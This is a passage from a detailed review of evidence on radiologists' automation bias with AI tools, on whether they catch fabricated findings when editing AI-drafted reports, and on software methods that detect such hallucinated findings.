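| Kim and colleagues, most experienced | The same | 63% | 63% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, each of three readers | Normal chest X-rays | 100%, 58%, 100% | 92%, 17%, 83% |

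Of these experiments, only the two in mammography suggest that false marks are harmless. The readers in the older one knew the CAD tool well and had seen many false marks, so they may have learnt to ignore them. The evidence is mixed even within mammography. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that readers recalled women with normal mammograms more often when the marks were larger, though the software may draw larger marks around more suspicious shadows. *The message matters* cites several experiments in which false CAD marks increased false alarms.

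The largest study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. It analysed how 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. When the AI was within 20 percentage points of the true probability, the radiologists' estimates improved by an average of 0.7 points, but when it was off by more than 80 points, their estimates became 16.8 points worse.

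All of those very large errors were overestimates, which are the closest equivalent of a fabricated finding. Smaller overestimates also did harm. When the AI's figure was 40 to 60 points too high, the radiologists' estimates became 5.0 points worse, but when it was too low by the same amount, they improved by 2.1 points. An underestimate can help when the radiologist's own estimate would have been even lower. For example, if the true probability is 60%, the AI gives 30% and a radiologist alone would have said 10%, the AI's figure still moves the radiologist in the right direction. Yu and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their data how the AI's errors affect radiologists' thinking.

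### Does experience protect radiologists?

The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong AI advice in the studies by Dratsch, Kim and Pesapane. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also reports that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict who benefited from it.

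These results are compatible because Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI, including the cases where it was right. Inexperienced radiologists may lose more from wrong advice and gain more from correct advice. In the aneurysm study, for example, the three least experienced radiologists' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with AI, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop was not statistically significant. A hospital that looked only at their overall accuracy could miss the extra false findings.

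One older analysis suggests that CAD can harm skilled readers' performance more than that of less skilled readers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed data from the British CAD trial, scoring each reader's unaided skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. They found two effects that an overall average would have hidden. CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less skilled readers on 45 relatively easy cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled readers on the 15 hardest cancers.

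But the six best readers may partly have been lucky. Someone who does unusually well in the unaided session will probably do less well in the next one, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to have mattered much, because skill and sensitivity were only weakly related in their data. The problem can be serious, though. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure radiologists' skill and the effect of AI, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

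In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists eight chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. About 28% of the radiologists gave the right diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% gave the wrong one both times. Gaube and colleagues call these groups "critical" and "susceptible". But if every radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would fall into each group by chance, so two cases per person are too few to identify the radiologists who need more training.

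### Smaller effects in more ordinary cases

Studies of AI errors usually use cases chosen to include many of them. Lemke and colleagues in Munich instead used chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* (2026). Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the cases five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial AI tools, with 14 days between sessions.

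None of the tools consistently improved the radiologists' accuracy. For pleural effusions and lung nodules, some radiologists did worse with certain tools than alone because of extra false positives. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. Four felt more confident even though they were not consistently more accurate, which is a concern for anyone who has to check a draft. However, the reference standard was mainly the original clinical reports, supplemented by CT where available, so some of the "false positives" may have been real findings.

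AI can also make radiologists more accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues had radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They found that the radiologists distinguished cancers from normal cases better with AI. Pesapane mentions another study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

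Such benefits do not contradict automation bias, because the overall result depends on how often the AI is wrong:

change in sensitivity = share of cancers AI finds × gain − share AI misses × loss

Suppose an AI tool misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 32 points, as in the eye-tracking experiment. Overall sensitivity then falls by 3.2 points, which the tool would offset if it raised sensitivity for the other 90% by about 3.6 points. But Taib and colleagues chose a set in which the tool missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. In that set, the same fall would reduce overall sensitivity by 11.2 points, and readers would need to gain about 17 points on the other cancers to offset it. An AI drafting tool could similarly improve reports on average while adding fabricated findings that the radiologist would not have written.

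### From marks to sentences

Errors and disease were both far more common in most of these experiments than they are in practice. In the eye-tracking experiment, the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, and two-thirds of the women had cancer. In North American screening about 0.4% do, according to the Harvard psychologist Jeremy Wolfe in a comment in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The experiments could therefore understate or overstate how often readers miss the AI's errors. Readers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as with rare cancers in screening. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, quoted by Hall, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists used to an accurate system may not notice when a software update changes its performance. But some researchers first showed readers only correct examples and then many errors, a harsher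 test than most radiologists will face.

The false findings in these experiments also tended to resemble real disease. The aneurysm software marked loops and branches of real arteries, and Matsumoto and colleagues put their false boxes on structures that people often mistake for nodules. A language model can fabricate a finding where the image shows nothing similar. A radiologist who checks the image should find that kind easier to reject, so the results may overstate the danger of the crudest fabrications, but only when the radiologist checks.

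Gaube and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a written draft, because the radiologists received a diagnosis in words. Human experts provided all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the "AI" advice as lower in quality, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy. They did worse when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. Radiologists' stated distrust of AI is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its errors.

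*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly. The concern is worth taking seriously, partly because CAD software that misses a broken rib just leaves it unmarked, whereas a draft may state that "the bones are unremarkable", which gives the radiologist a stronger reason not to look. The radiologists in these experiments also had to enter their own rating, diagnosis or recall decision for every case, whereas a radiologist can sign a draft without doing so.

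## Do radiologists correct the errors in AI drafts?

Radiologists usually finish reports faster when they edit AI drafts than when they work without them, and reviewers rate the edited reports about the same or slightly higher. These results don't show how well radiologists remove fabricated findings, because most of the studies measured the overall quality of the final report. As of December 2026, no published study appears to give the share of fabricated findings that remain after radiologists edit the drafts.

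### An experiment with planted errors

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) is the closest attempt to answer this question, but it had only three readers, a radiologist and two residents. They reported 20 chest CT scans, each starting half of their reports from the usual template for a normal scan and half from a simulated AI draft. The scans that came with drafts varied by reader, so the researchers could compare reports on the same scan written with and without a draft.

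GPT-4 wrote these drafts from each scan's original report, not from the images. It inserted the report's findings into the template and, in half the cases, added one to three errors, such as a false finding or an omission. The readers edited the text until they were willing to sign it. An experienced radiologist then checked the 59 usable reports for clinically significant errors.

Reports that started from drafts averaged 0.27 such errors, compared with 0.38 for those that started from the template. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. Most of the saving came from one reader, whose mean time dropped from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015.

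The averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 errors in 29 reports without. These counts are too small to show whether drafts reduce or increase errors. A rough calculation that treats the errors as independent gives a 95% range from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more. Acosta and colleagues call the work a pilot study and ask for a larger trial with real drafts.

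They also don't report how many of the planted errors survived. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, for a total of between 15 and 45. The readers may have caught all of these and made the eight remaining errors themselves. But if only 15 errors were planted and all eight remaining errors were among them, more than half survived. The share that survived could be even higher, because the reviewer counted only clinically significant errors. The radiologists in *RadMatch* judged most hallucinations insignificant, so a count like this one could miss many of the fabricated findings still in the reports.

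Parts of the study's design probably made the drafts look safer than a hospital's would be. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, which would draw a reader's eye to a fabricated pneumothorax but not to a missing rib fracture. Apart from the planted errors, the findings came from human reports, so the drafts were probably more accurate than a real model's. The normal template was also a weak comparison because it describes every organ as healthy. A reader who overlooks an effusion when using the template signs a statement that there is none, whereas most of the drafts already mentioned the effusion. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

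### When checking is the whole job

Later studies with planted errors have mostly tested whether people or software can score a report, which is easier than editing one for signature. In *RadMatch*, radiologists only had to log errors. They logged an average of 1.3 per reading in reports with one or two planted errors and 2.7 in reports with three or four. If reports averaged the midpoint of each range, the number logged was roughly 87% of the number planted in the first group, 77% in the second, and 70% in reports with five to seven. The radiologists raised few false alarms, logging only three errors in 32 readings of reports with none planted.

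These percentages are probably optimistic for everyday practice. A radiologist editing a draft also has to search the image for omissions, word the report and move on to the next patient. The reports in *RadMatch* had far more errors than a good model's drafts would, which may have kept the radiologists alert.

Radiologists also disagree about what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed reports drafted by a model called MAIRA-X and reports written by radiologists. They made 369 corrections to the AI reports, but at least two reviewers agreed on only 74 of these, or 20%. For the human reports, the figure was 15%. Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, such as whether to mention a slightly enlarged heart. But a hospital normally has one radiologist sign each report, so an error that only a colleague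 would have noticed stays in the report.

Research on other medical records has produced clearer figures. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also reports that some consequential errors persisted even in simulations, and that omissions may be especially hard to spot. These results suggest that human review can remove most errors from a poor draft, but they can't be applied directly to imaging because a doctor who checks a note can remember the conversation.

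### Faster readings, and more drafts accepted unchanged

Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues tested real drafts on a larger set of images, using AIRead, the Soombit.ai model that later did well in the Seoul study. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays in late 2023, first without AI and then, in a second session, with drafts. Reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Two senior chest radiologists scored the reports from both sessions. The median scores did not change, although both agreement and quality improved overall in statistical tests.

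With drafts, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions and from 84.3% to 90.8% for abnormalities in the outline of the mediastinum. Practice may explain part of these gains, because everyone worked without AI first. Sensitivity also doesn't show whether radiologists catch fabricated findings. A radiologist who accepted every abnormality in the drafts would sign every fabrication, but would still gain sensitivity whenever a draft included a real abnormality that he or she would have missed.

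One of the five readers took longer with the AI drafts than without them. Hong and colleagues describe this reader as sceptical of the drafts throughout the study, while the others tended to accept them. A draft saves every radiologist roughly the same amount of dictation, so much of the difference in reading time probably comes from how long they spent checking and rewriting. If so, the other four saved some of their time by checking less. That would be dangerous only when the draft was wrong, and an average reading time does not separate wrong drafts from correct ones.

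In a follow-up, Hong and colleagues studied how radiologists' behaviour changed as they got used to drafts. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* reports that five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from KARA-CXR. The share of drafts they approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2% over the experiment, and reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. They accepted 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% of those for abnormal ones.

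### Earned trust or falling vigilance?

The rise in acceptance has an innocent explanation. Radiologists who are new to a drafting tool may reword correct sentences to suit their own style, and stop bothering once they are used to it. They may also have learnt which kinds of statement the model usually gets right. But they may have begun to check less carefully and to approve drafts that they would have corrected at the start. Acceptance depends on how they treat both good and bad drafts:

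share accepted = share of sound drafts × acceptance of sound drafts + share of faulty drafts × acceptance of faulty drafts

A rise in the acceptance rate could mean that radiologists are accepting more sound drafts or more faulty ones. Suppose that 70% of the drafts were entirely sound, and that radiologists at first accepted 78% of those and none of the faulty ones, for an overall rate of 54.6%. The rate would rise to 60.2% if they came to accept 86% of the sound drafts and still rejected every faulty one, which would be an improvement. It would also rise to 60.2% if they still accepted 78% of the sound drafts but began accepting about 19% of the faulty ones.

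Hong and colleagues say that radiologists' growing comfort with unmodified drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and that the changes may be too small to matter in practice. Median agreement and quality scores stayed stable for normal X-rays, where any reported abnormality would be false. This is slight evidence that vigilance did not fall. But a median can stay the same while a sizeable minority of reports gets worse, and the scores for abnormal X-rays did vary.

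Readers can also check a model's suggestions less carefully as they come to trust it more. A team led by Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University studied how people reading chest images respond to a language model's suggestions and reasons. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions and more likely to accept incorrect ones. Expertise gave some protection, more than confidence did. Better-written AI drafts may affect radiologists the same way, even if the findings are no more accurate.

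Radiologists' opinions of an AI tool are a poor guide to whether they will correct its errors. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) reports that most of the thoracic radiologists in a survey did not consider AI-generated chest reports reliable enough to replace radiologists' own. But in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong AI advice still misled radiologists who had a low opinion of such advice.

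To test whether radiologists learn when to trust the model, researchers could plant equally difficult fabrications in the first and last hundred drafts that each radiologist sees. If radiologists caught as many fabrications at the end as at the beginning while accepting more of the sound drafts, they would have learnt this. Until someone runs such a test, hospitals shouldn't treat rising acceptance as evidence that the drafts are safe.

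### Drafts in a working hospital

The best evidence from ordinary practice comes from the Illinois system. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists there reported with the help of AI drafts against 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the tool. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists in the same departments who did not use the drafts showed no such change, so a general speed-up at the hospitals is unlikely to explain the drop. These times are several times as long as those in Hong's experiments. The researchers may have measured time differently, but people who read X-rays in 20 seconds for a study may also check less than they would with real patients.

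Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports, half written before the tool was introduced and half written with its drafts. The reviewers did not know which were which and never reviewed their own reports. They rated accuracy on a four-point scale and found no significant difference between the two groups of reports. The groups also did not differ in how often reviewers noted omissions or "extraneous content", the category closest to fabricated findings.

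This is the most reassuring result so far because it comes from live care and separates added content from missing content. But it covers only the final reports, so it doesn't show how many fabrications the drafts contained or how many the radiologists removed. Reviewers looked at 400 reports with drafts, and if 1% of those contained a fabricated finding, there would be only about four to find. The reviewers also agreed on the accuracy score for only 61.4% of the reports, and the X-rays were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

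Huang and colleagues also measured how much of each draft the radiologists changed. They counted the words replaced, added or deleted and divided by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other body parts. A quarter of the chest drafts had a ratio of 0.16 or less, and another quarter had 0.60 or more. Radiologists therefore edited most drafts before signing them. They still saved time on the non-chest drafts, even though they changed so much of the text.

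The amount of editing doesn't reliably show how many errors radiologists corrected. Suppose the draft for the 71-year-old woman is 40 words long. A radiologist who deletes "Small right pneumothorax" removes a dangerous fabrication with only three word edits, a score of 0.075. Changing "The heart is normal in size" to "Normal heart size" takes four edits, a score of 0.10, but doesn't change the meaning. A radiologist may therefore edit a draft heavily and still miss a fabricated finding, or leave a draft unedited because it had no errors.

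The number of corrections issued after signing hardly changed. Radiologists added a correcting note to 16 of the earlier reports (about 0.13%) and 17 of those that began as drafts (about 0.14%). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that quality held up, but the evidence is weak. If about 4% of ordinary radiology reports contain an error, each group of 11,980 reports would include almost 480 with errors, roughly 30 times the number of notes. Someone has to notice an error before a radiologist can correct it, and the doctor who ordered an X-ray may have no reason to question a report of a small nodule.

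Other evidence on edited drafts is mixed. Huang and colleagues mention a study by Tanno and colleagues in which raters preferred radiologists' own reports to edited AI reports for images from MIMIC-CXR, but not for images from another collection. They attribute the difference to the model's errors and to differences in how hospitals write reports. A rater may therefore dislike an edited draft because its style is unfamiliar.

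### Aidoc's First Read results

On November 30, 2026, the company Aidoc released preliminary results for First Read, an investigational tool that drafts reports for CT scans and chest X-rays. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a review of more than 20,000 cases. Independent specialists rated each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which reports radiologists had written with the tool.

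| Examination | Reviewers agreed, without First Read | Reviewers agreed, with First Read | Discrepancies, without First Read | Discrepancies, with First Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 94.5% | 97.0% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 93.9% | 96.2% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The table shows only discrepancies that the reviewers thought likely to matter clinically. These fell by 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays. With this many cases, chance probably explains little of the difference, and the rates without AI are close to the usual rate of about 4% in daily practice. If the results hold up, they would be the strongest evidence yet that drafts can make final reports more accurate as well as faster to produce.

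How far to trust Aidoc's results depends on why some cases had a draft and others did not. Blinding stops reviewers from favouring the tool, but it does not make the cases with and without drafts comparable. If the more careful radiologists were the first to adopt First Read, or if radiologists used it for simple scans and dictated reports on the complicated ones, the reports with drafts would contain fewer discrepancies even if the tool had no effect. Random allocation would prevent this, but a statement that the review was blinded does not show that Aidoc allocated cases at random.

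The discrepancy rates also count false statements and omissions together. A reviewer who reads the report before looking at the scan may also miss some fabrications for the same reason the first radiologist did.

### How a lower error rate can hide new errors

Aidoc's CT figures amount to 44 significant discrepancies per 1,000 reports without First Read and 24 with it. The following breakdown is invented, but both versions of the result fit those totals.

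| Discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports | Without drafts | With drafts, if both kinds fall | With drafts, if false findings triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or misread findings | 40 | 22 | 12 |
| False findings | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 44 | 24 | 24 |

The result in the last column is possible because drafts can prevent missed abnormalities, which make up most human errors, while introducing false findings. If a draft mentions an effusion the radiologist overlooked, the radiologist has a second chance to see it. If it mentions an effusion that isn't there, it can create an error the radiologist would probably not have made alone. Total errors fall as long as drafts prevent more misses than they add false findings. However, the patients who benefit are different from those given a false finding, who may need another scan.

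*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* measured this kind of exchange in a related task, in which the language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested diagnoses from the written findings of brain MRI scans. Radiologists changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases after seeing its suggestions. They went from wrong to right in 104 cases and from right to wrong in 24, almost 5% of the total. Overall accuracy rose from 77.2% to 93.2%. The model was given the findings as text, so its errors were not fabricated findings, but the results do show that AI help can raise average accuracy while causing new mistakes. Wrong suggestions also spoiled many ratings in Dratsch's mammography experiment.

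The balance also depends on how many patients are ill. KARA-CXR's unedited drafts caught more of the X-rays that needed attention than the radiologists did, but raised about three times as many false alarms. At those rates, if half of 1,000 patients needed attention, the drafts would miss 94 abnormalities and raise 95 false alarms, compared with 203 and 32 for the radiologists, so the drafts would make fewer errors in total. If only one in ten needed attention, the drafts would miss about 19 abnormalities and raise 171 false alarms, compared with 41 and 58 for the radiologists, and would make almost twice as many errors in total. The same model could therefore reduce errors in an emergency department and increase them in a clinic that screens healthy people. Editing should reduce the false alarms, but how much depends on how many of them radiologists catch, which nobody seems to have measured.

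Some AI models add false findings without reducing the number of missed abnormalities. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which evaluators found false positives in 11.3% of ratings of unedited AI reports and 9.7% of ratings of radiologists' reports. False negatives were slightly more common in the AI reports, at 18.5% versus 17.8%. Radiologists editing drafts like these would have to remove extra false findings and would get little help with the abnormalities they tend to miss.

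AI drafts also contain some errors that radiologists seldom make. A radiologist dictating a report has little reason to compare an X-ray with an earlier one that does not exist, or to describe a breathing tube in a patient who has none. Reviewers who use RADPEER mainly judge whether they agree with a colleague's interpretation of the image. If they agree that a patient has a small left effusion, they may give the report the best score even though it calls the effusion "unchanged" and the patient has never had a chest X-ray before. To catch that error, a reviewer would also have to check the patient's records.

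## Can software detect a fabricated finding?

Software can detect some fabricated findings, but how many depends on what it checks the draft against. Some programs read only the text and look for contradictions. Others ask the model the same question many times and flag answers that vary. Only a program that uses the image can show that a consistent, well-written statement is false, and even these programs miss fabrications and flag true findings.

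### Proofreading the text

Researchers first tested language models as proofreaders of human-written reports. Roman Gertz and colleagues in Cologne put 150 errors into 100 of 200 X-ray, CT and MRI reports, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). The errors included missing words, inserted words, misspellings and left-right mix-ups. GPT-4 found 82.7% of them. Two senior radiologists found 89.3% on average, and two attending radiologists and two residents found 80.0%.

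In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), Sun, Teichman and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 to find four types of error in chest X-ray reports: a wrongly added or missing "no", the wrong side of the body, an altered detail such as a measurement, and a transcription error. On test reports, the trained model found 64% to 76% of the errors, depending on the type, and 83% to 91% of its flags were correct.

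Sun and colleagues then ran this model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports from a New York hospital. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606 reports, about 1.1%. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the 606. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163. The radiologists did not review the unflagged reports, so these figures don't show how many errors the models missed. They probably missed many, since the most common error, an overlooked abnormality, usually leaves no contradiction in the text.

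A much smaller model did better on a narrower task. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter model on cancer scan reports from Oxford. It found 94.7% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the unaltered reports. The best general model given only instructions, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, found 84.6% and wrongly flagged 14.2%. After the researchers trained it for the task, it matched the small model.

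Results on real reports are weaker. Shen, Wu and colleagues, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave DeepSeek-R1 six example reports and then a test set of Chinese emergency reports with 64 planted errors. It found 54 (84.4%), but only four of the eight errors that consisted of an inserted wrong word or phrase. It also flagged 207 of 800 real reports, of which 117 had a true error, so 43% of the flagged reports were false alarms.

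Some false alarms come from reading the text too literally. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report Error Detection* (2025) traced many to trivial mismatches between the body of a report and its header, such as in dates or details of the clinical history. Removing the header stopped these false alarms. A further pass compared each remaining suspected contradiction with the whole report and dismissed those that radiologists would accept in routine work.

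### A fabrication that fits the text

The planted errors in these studies were mostly of a kind that a reader can find without the image. Warr and colleagues made sure of it by altering only the conclusion of each report, so that it no longer matched the findings. A fabricated finding in an AI draft need not contradict anything. Consider this invented draft for the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia, a left effusion and a broken left rib:

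> **Comparison:** None.
> **Findings:** Pneumonia at the right lung base. Small left pleural effusion, unchanged. Small right pneumothorax. No rib fracture.
> **Impression:** Right basal pneumonia. Small right pleural effusion. Small right pneumothorax.

| Error in the draft | Clue in the text | Can a text-only check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion on the right in the impression | The findings place it on the left | Yes |
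| Effusion "unchanged" | The comparison line lists no earlier study | Yes, if the check includes that line |
| "Small right pneumothorax" | None, because both sections agree | No |
| "No rib fracture" | None | No |

Software that checks only a report's text is better suited to catching human slips than machine fabrications. A person who dictates "left" in one place and "right" in another creates a contradiction that the software can detect. A language model generates the impression using the findings it has already written, so a fabricated pneumothorax will probably appear in both sections. Text checks could still help after editing, for example if the radiologist deletes the pneumothorax from the findings but forgets to remove it from the impression.

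Invented comparisons are the one kind of fabrication that software could catch without a language model, by checking the hospital's archive for an earlier examination. But a proofreading program that removes the report's header to avoid false alarms may also remove the line showing that there was no earlier examination.

### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, used this to decide which answers to withhold. They put each question about an image to the model 15 times, at a setting that makes its output vary. The same model then sorted the answers into groups with the same meaning, and the researchers calculated the discrete semantic entropy (DSE):

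DSE = −Σ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and about 1.18 if all 15 differ.

Five answers are enough to show how it works. Suppose that a model receives the woman's X-ray and the question "What is the main abnormality?", and answers:

1. "Small right pneumothorax."
2. "A small amount of air around the right lung."
3. "Right pneumothorax, small."
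4. "Left pleural effusion."
5. "Pneumonia at the right base."

The first three answers mean the same, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the DSE is 0.13 + 0.14 + 0.14, or 0.41. With a threshold of 0.3, the software would withhold the answer. If the fourth answer had also been a pneumothorax, the DSE would have been 0.22 and the software would have shown the fabricated finding. If all five answers had been a pneumothorax, the DSE would have been 0, the best possible score, even though the woman has no pneumothorax.

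Across 706 questions, GPT-4o gave the right answer 51.7% of the time. When the researchers kept only questions with a DSE of 0.3 or less, its accuracy rose to 76.3%, but it answered just 334 questions and left 53% unanswered. GPT-4.1 answered 499 and improved from 54.8% to about 68%. (The paper's abstract gives 63.8%, which does not fit its own subtotals.)

Much of GPT-4o's improvement came from dropping the hard questions. Of the 334 it still answered, 294 asked only about the type of scan, the plane or the organ shown. This change in the mix would have raised overall accuracy to about 69% even if accuracy within each category had not improved. One of the two collections had 125 questions about abnormalities, which are more relevant to fabricated findings. After filtering, GPT-4o answered 11 of these and got four right. GPT-4.1 answered 31 and got three right, so 28 wrong answers were consistent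 enough to pass the filter.

The threshold is also poorly suited to yes-or-no questions, for which the DSE cannot exceed log₁₀ 2, or 0.301. With a threshold of 0.3, the software would withhold an answer only if the 15 answers split eight to seven. If a generator assigned a 62% probability to a fabricated effusion, as in the earlier example of a language prior, the DSE would typically be about 0.29 and the answer would pass. A hospital that wanted to check each finding separately would need a much lower threshold.

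No entropy threshold can catch a fabrication that the model repeats every time, because entropy measures only whether the answers agree. Comparing repeated answers is therefore least useful for catching fabrications that come from a strong language prior.

### Testing whether a phrase depends on the image

Some systems use a grounding model to draw a box on the image around the area that each statement refers to. The box shows a radiologist where to look, but it doesn't confirm that the statement is true. A grounding model asked to locate a "small right pneumothorax" can mark the top of the right lung whether or not there is air around the lung.

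Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained a checker to judge a finding and its location together. They altered findings and locations in real reports to create false pairs, then trained the model to tell these from the true ones. On AI-generated reports, the checker's results had a concordance correlation of 0.997 with checks against reference data, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows how closely the two sets of scores match, but not what share of fabricated findings the checker would catch or how many true ones it would wrongly flag.

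CLEAR, a method that Zou and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the box only to choose which part of the image to blur. It splits the draft into short phrases and has another model find the image region that each phrase should depend on. It blurs that region, gives the altered image back to the drafting model and compares the new draft with the old one. If "small right pneumothorax" still appears after the edge of the right lung is blurred, the phrase probably did not come from that part of the image. CLEAR also measures how well the phrase matches the image before and after blurring, and combines these results into a risk score.

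The researchers tested such scores using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated phrase gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one. Random scoring would give 50%. For MedGemma's drafts on MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR reached 79.75%, compared with 73.36% for semantic entropy and 70.02% for RadFlag, which also relies on repeated sampling. For drafts by Qwen, a general-purpose model, CLEAR reached 68.40%. Even on MedGemma's drafts, CLEAR would give the supported phrase the higher risk score in about one pair in five. A hospital also can't work out from an AUROC how many false alarms to expect at a given setting.

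Two language models had labelled the phrases in that test by comparing them with reference reports, so some of the "hallucinations" may have been real findings that the radiologist left out. The researchers therefore built a smaller set of 200 phrases, half altered in one detail, and had two clinicians review the labels. On this set, CLEAR's AUROC for report phrases was almost the same, at 80.10%.

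Statements that something is normal or absent made up 79.6% of CLEAR's false alarms and 87.4% of the hallucinations it missed. "No rib fracture" may stay in the draft after blurring whether it is true or false, because there is no visible abnormality to remove. CLEAR should also be better at catching findings that come from a language prior than those that come from misread shadows. If the model mistook a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, blurring the fold could remove the pneumothorax from the draft, and the finding would look well supported. So far the method works only on flat images, not on CT or MRI volumes.

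### A second reading of the image

Another approach is to have a separate model read the image and compare its results with the draft. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a checker called RAD-LINTER. An image classifier scores each X-ray for nine abnormalities, and a small language model flags any disagreement between those scores and the report. In the main test, it flagged 97.7% of mismatched pairs and 0.6% of matching ones. A keyword-based program flagged 85.5% and 24.4%, respectively.

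These excellent results measure how well RAD-LINTER understands a report's wording, not how often it detects fabricated findings. The researchers paired reports with scores from other patients and treated the scores as correct. If the classifier gave a clearly low score to 80% of patients without an effusion, RAD-LINTER could flag only about 78% of fabricated effusions, however well it reads the text. It would also flag any real effusion that the classifier missed. In the main test, the disputed finding was never pneumothorax and never had a doubtful score.

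In *CheXPoT*, Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026) tested an image classifier on actual AI drafts and let the software rewrite them. Their system turns each draft into a list of claims, compares the claims with the classifier's results and removes those the classifier doesn't support. For MedGemma's drafts on 4,145 chest X-rays, precision across all labels rose from 19.2% to 46.8%. Of the X-rays whose reference report had no abnormality, the drafts called 14.5% normal before the rewrite and 67.2% after it.

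The correction also removed real findings. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Guo and colleagues report, so they are approximate.

| Finding | False mentions, before → after | True mentions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 344 → 28 | 32 → 15 |
| Pleural effusion | 918 → 164 | 196 → 99 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 369 → 59 | 47 → 29 |
| Enlarged heart | 720 → 218 | 100 → 66 |

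For pneumothorax, the system removed more than 90% of the false mentions but also more than half of the true ones. Here too, "false" means only that the finding was absent from the radiologist's report. Neither the original drafts nor the corrected ones identified any of the 56 X-rays with a fracture.

A loss on this scale would matter less if the software flagged doubtful findings instead of deleting them. A radiologist who sees "small right pneumothorax" with a warning beside it can look at the lung and decide. If the software has deleted the line, the radiologist has no reason to look there, and the report may now omit a real pneumothorax.

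For CT, the best evidence comes from tests of general-purpose models as reviewers. *RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) uses emergency abdominal CT scans with preliminary reports, mostly by trainees, and senior radiologists' corrections. It adds plausible false corrections written by GPT-5.2, which a radiologist confirmed were wrong. Each model received the preliminary report, a proposed correction and images from the scan, and had to agree, partly agree or disagree with the correction.

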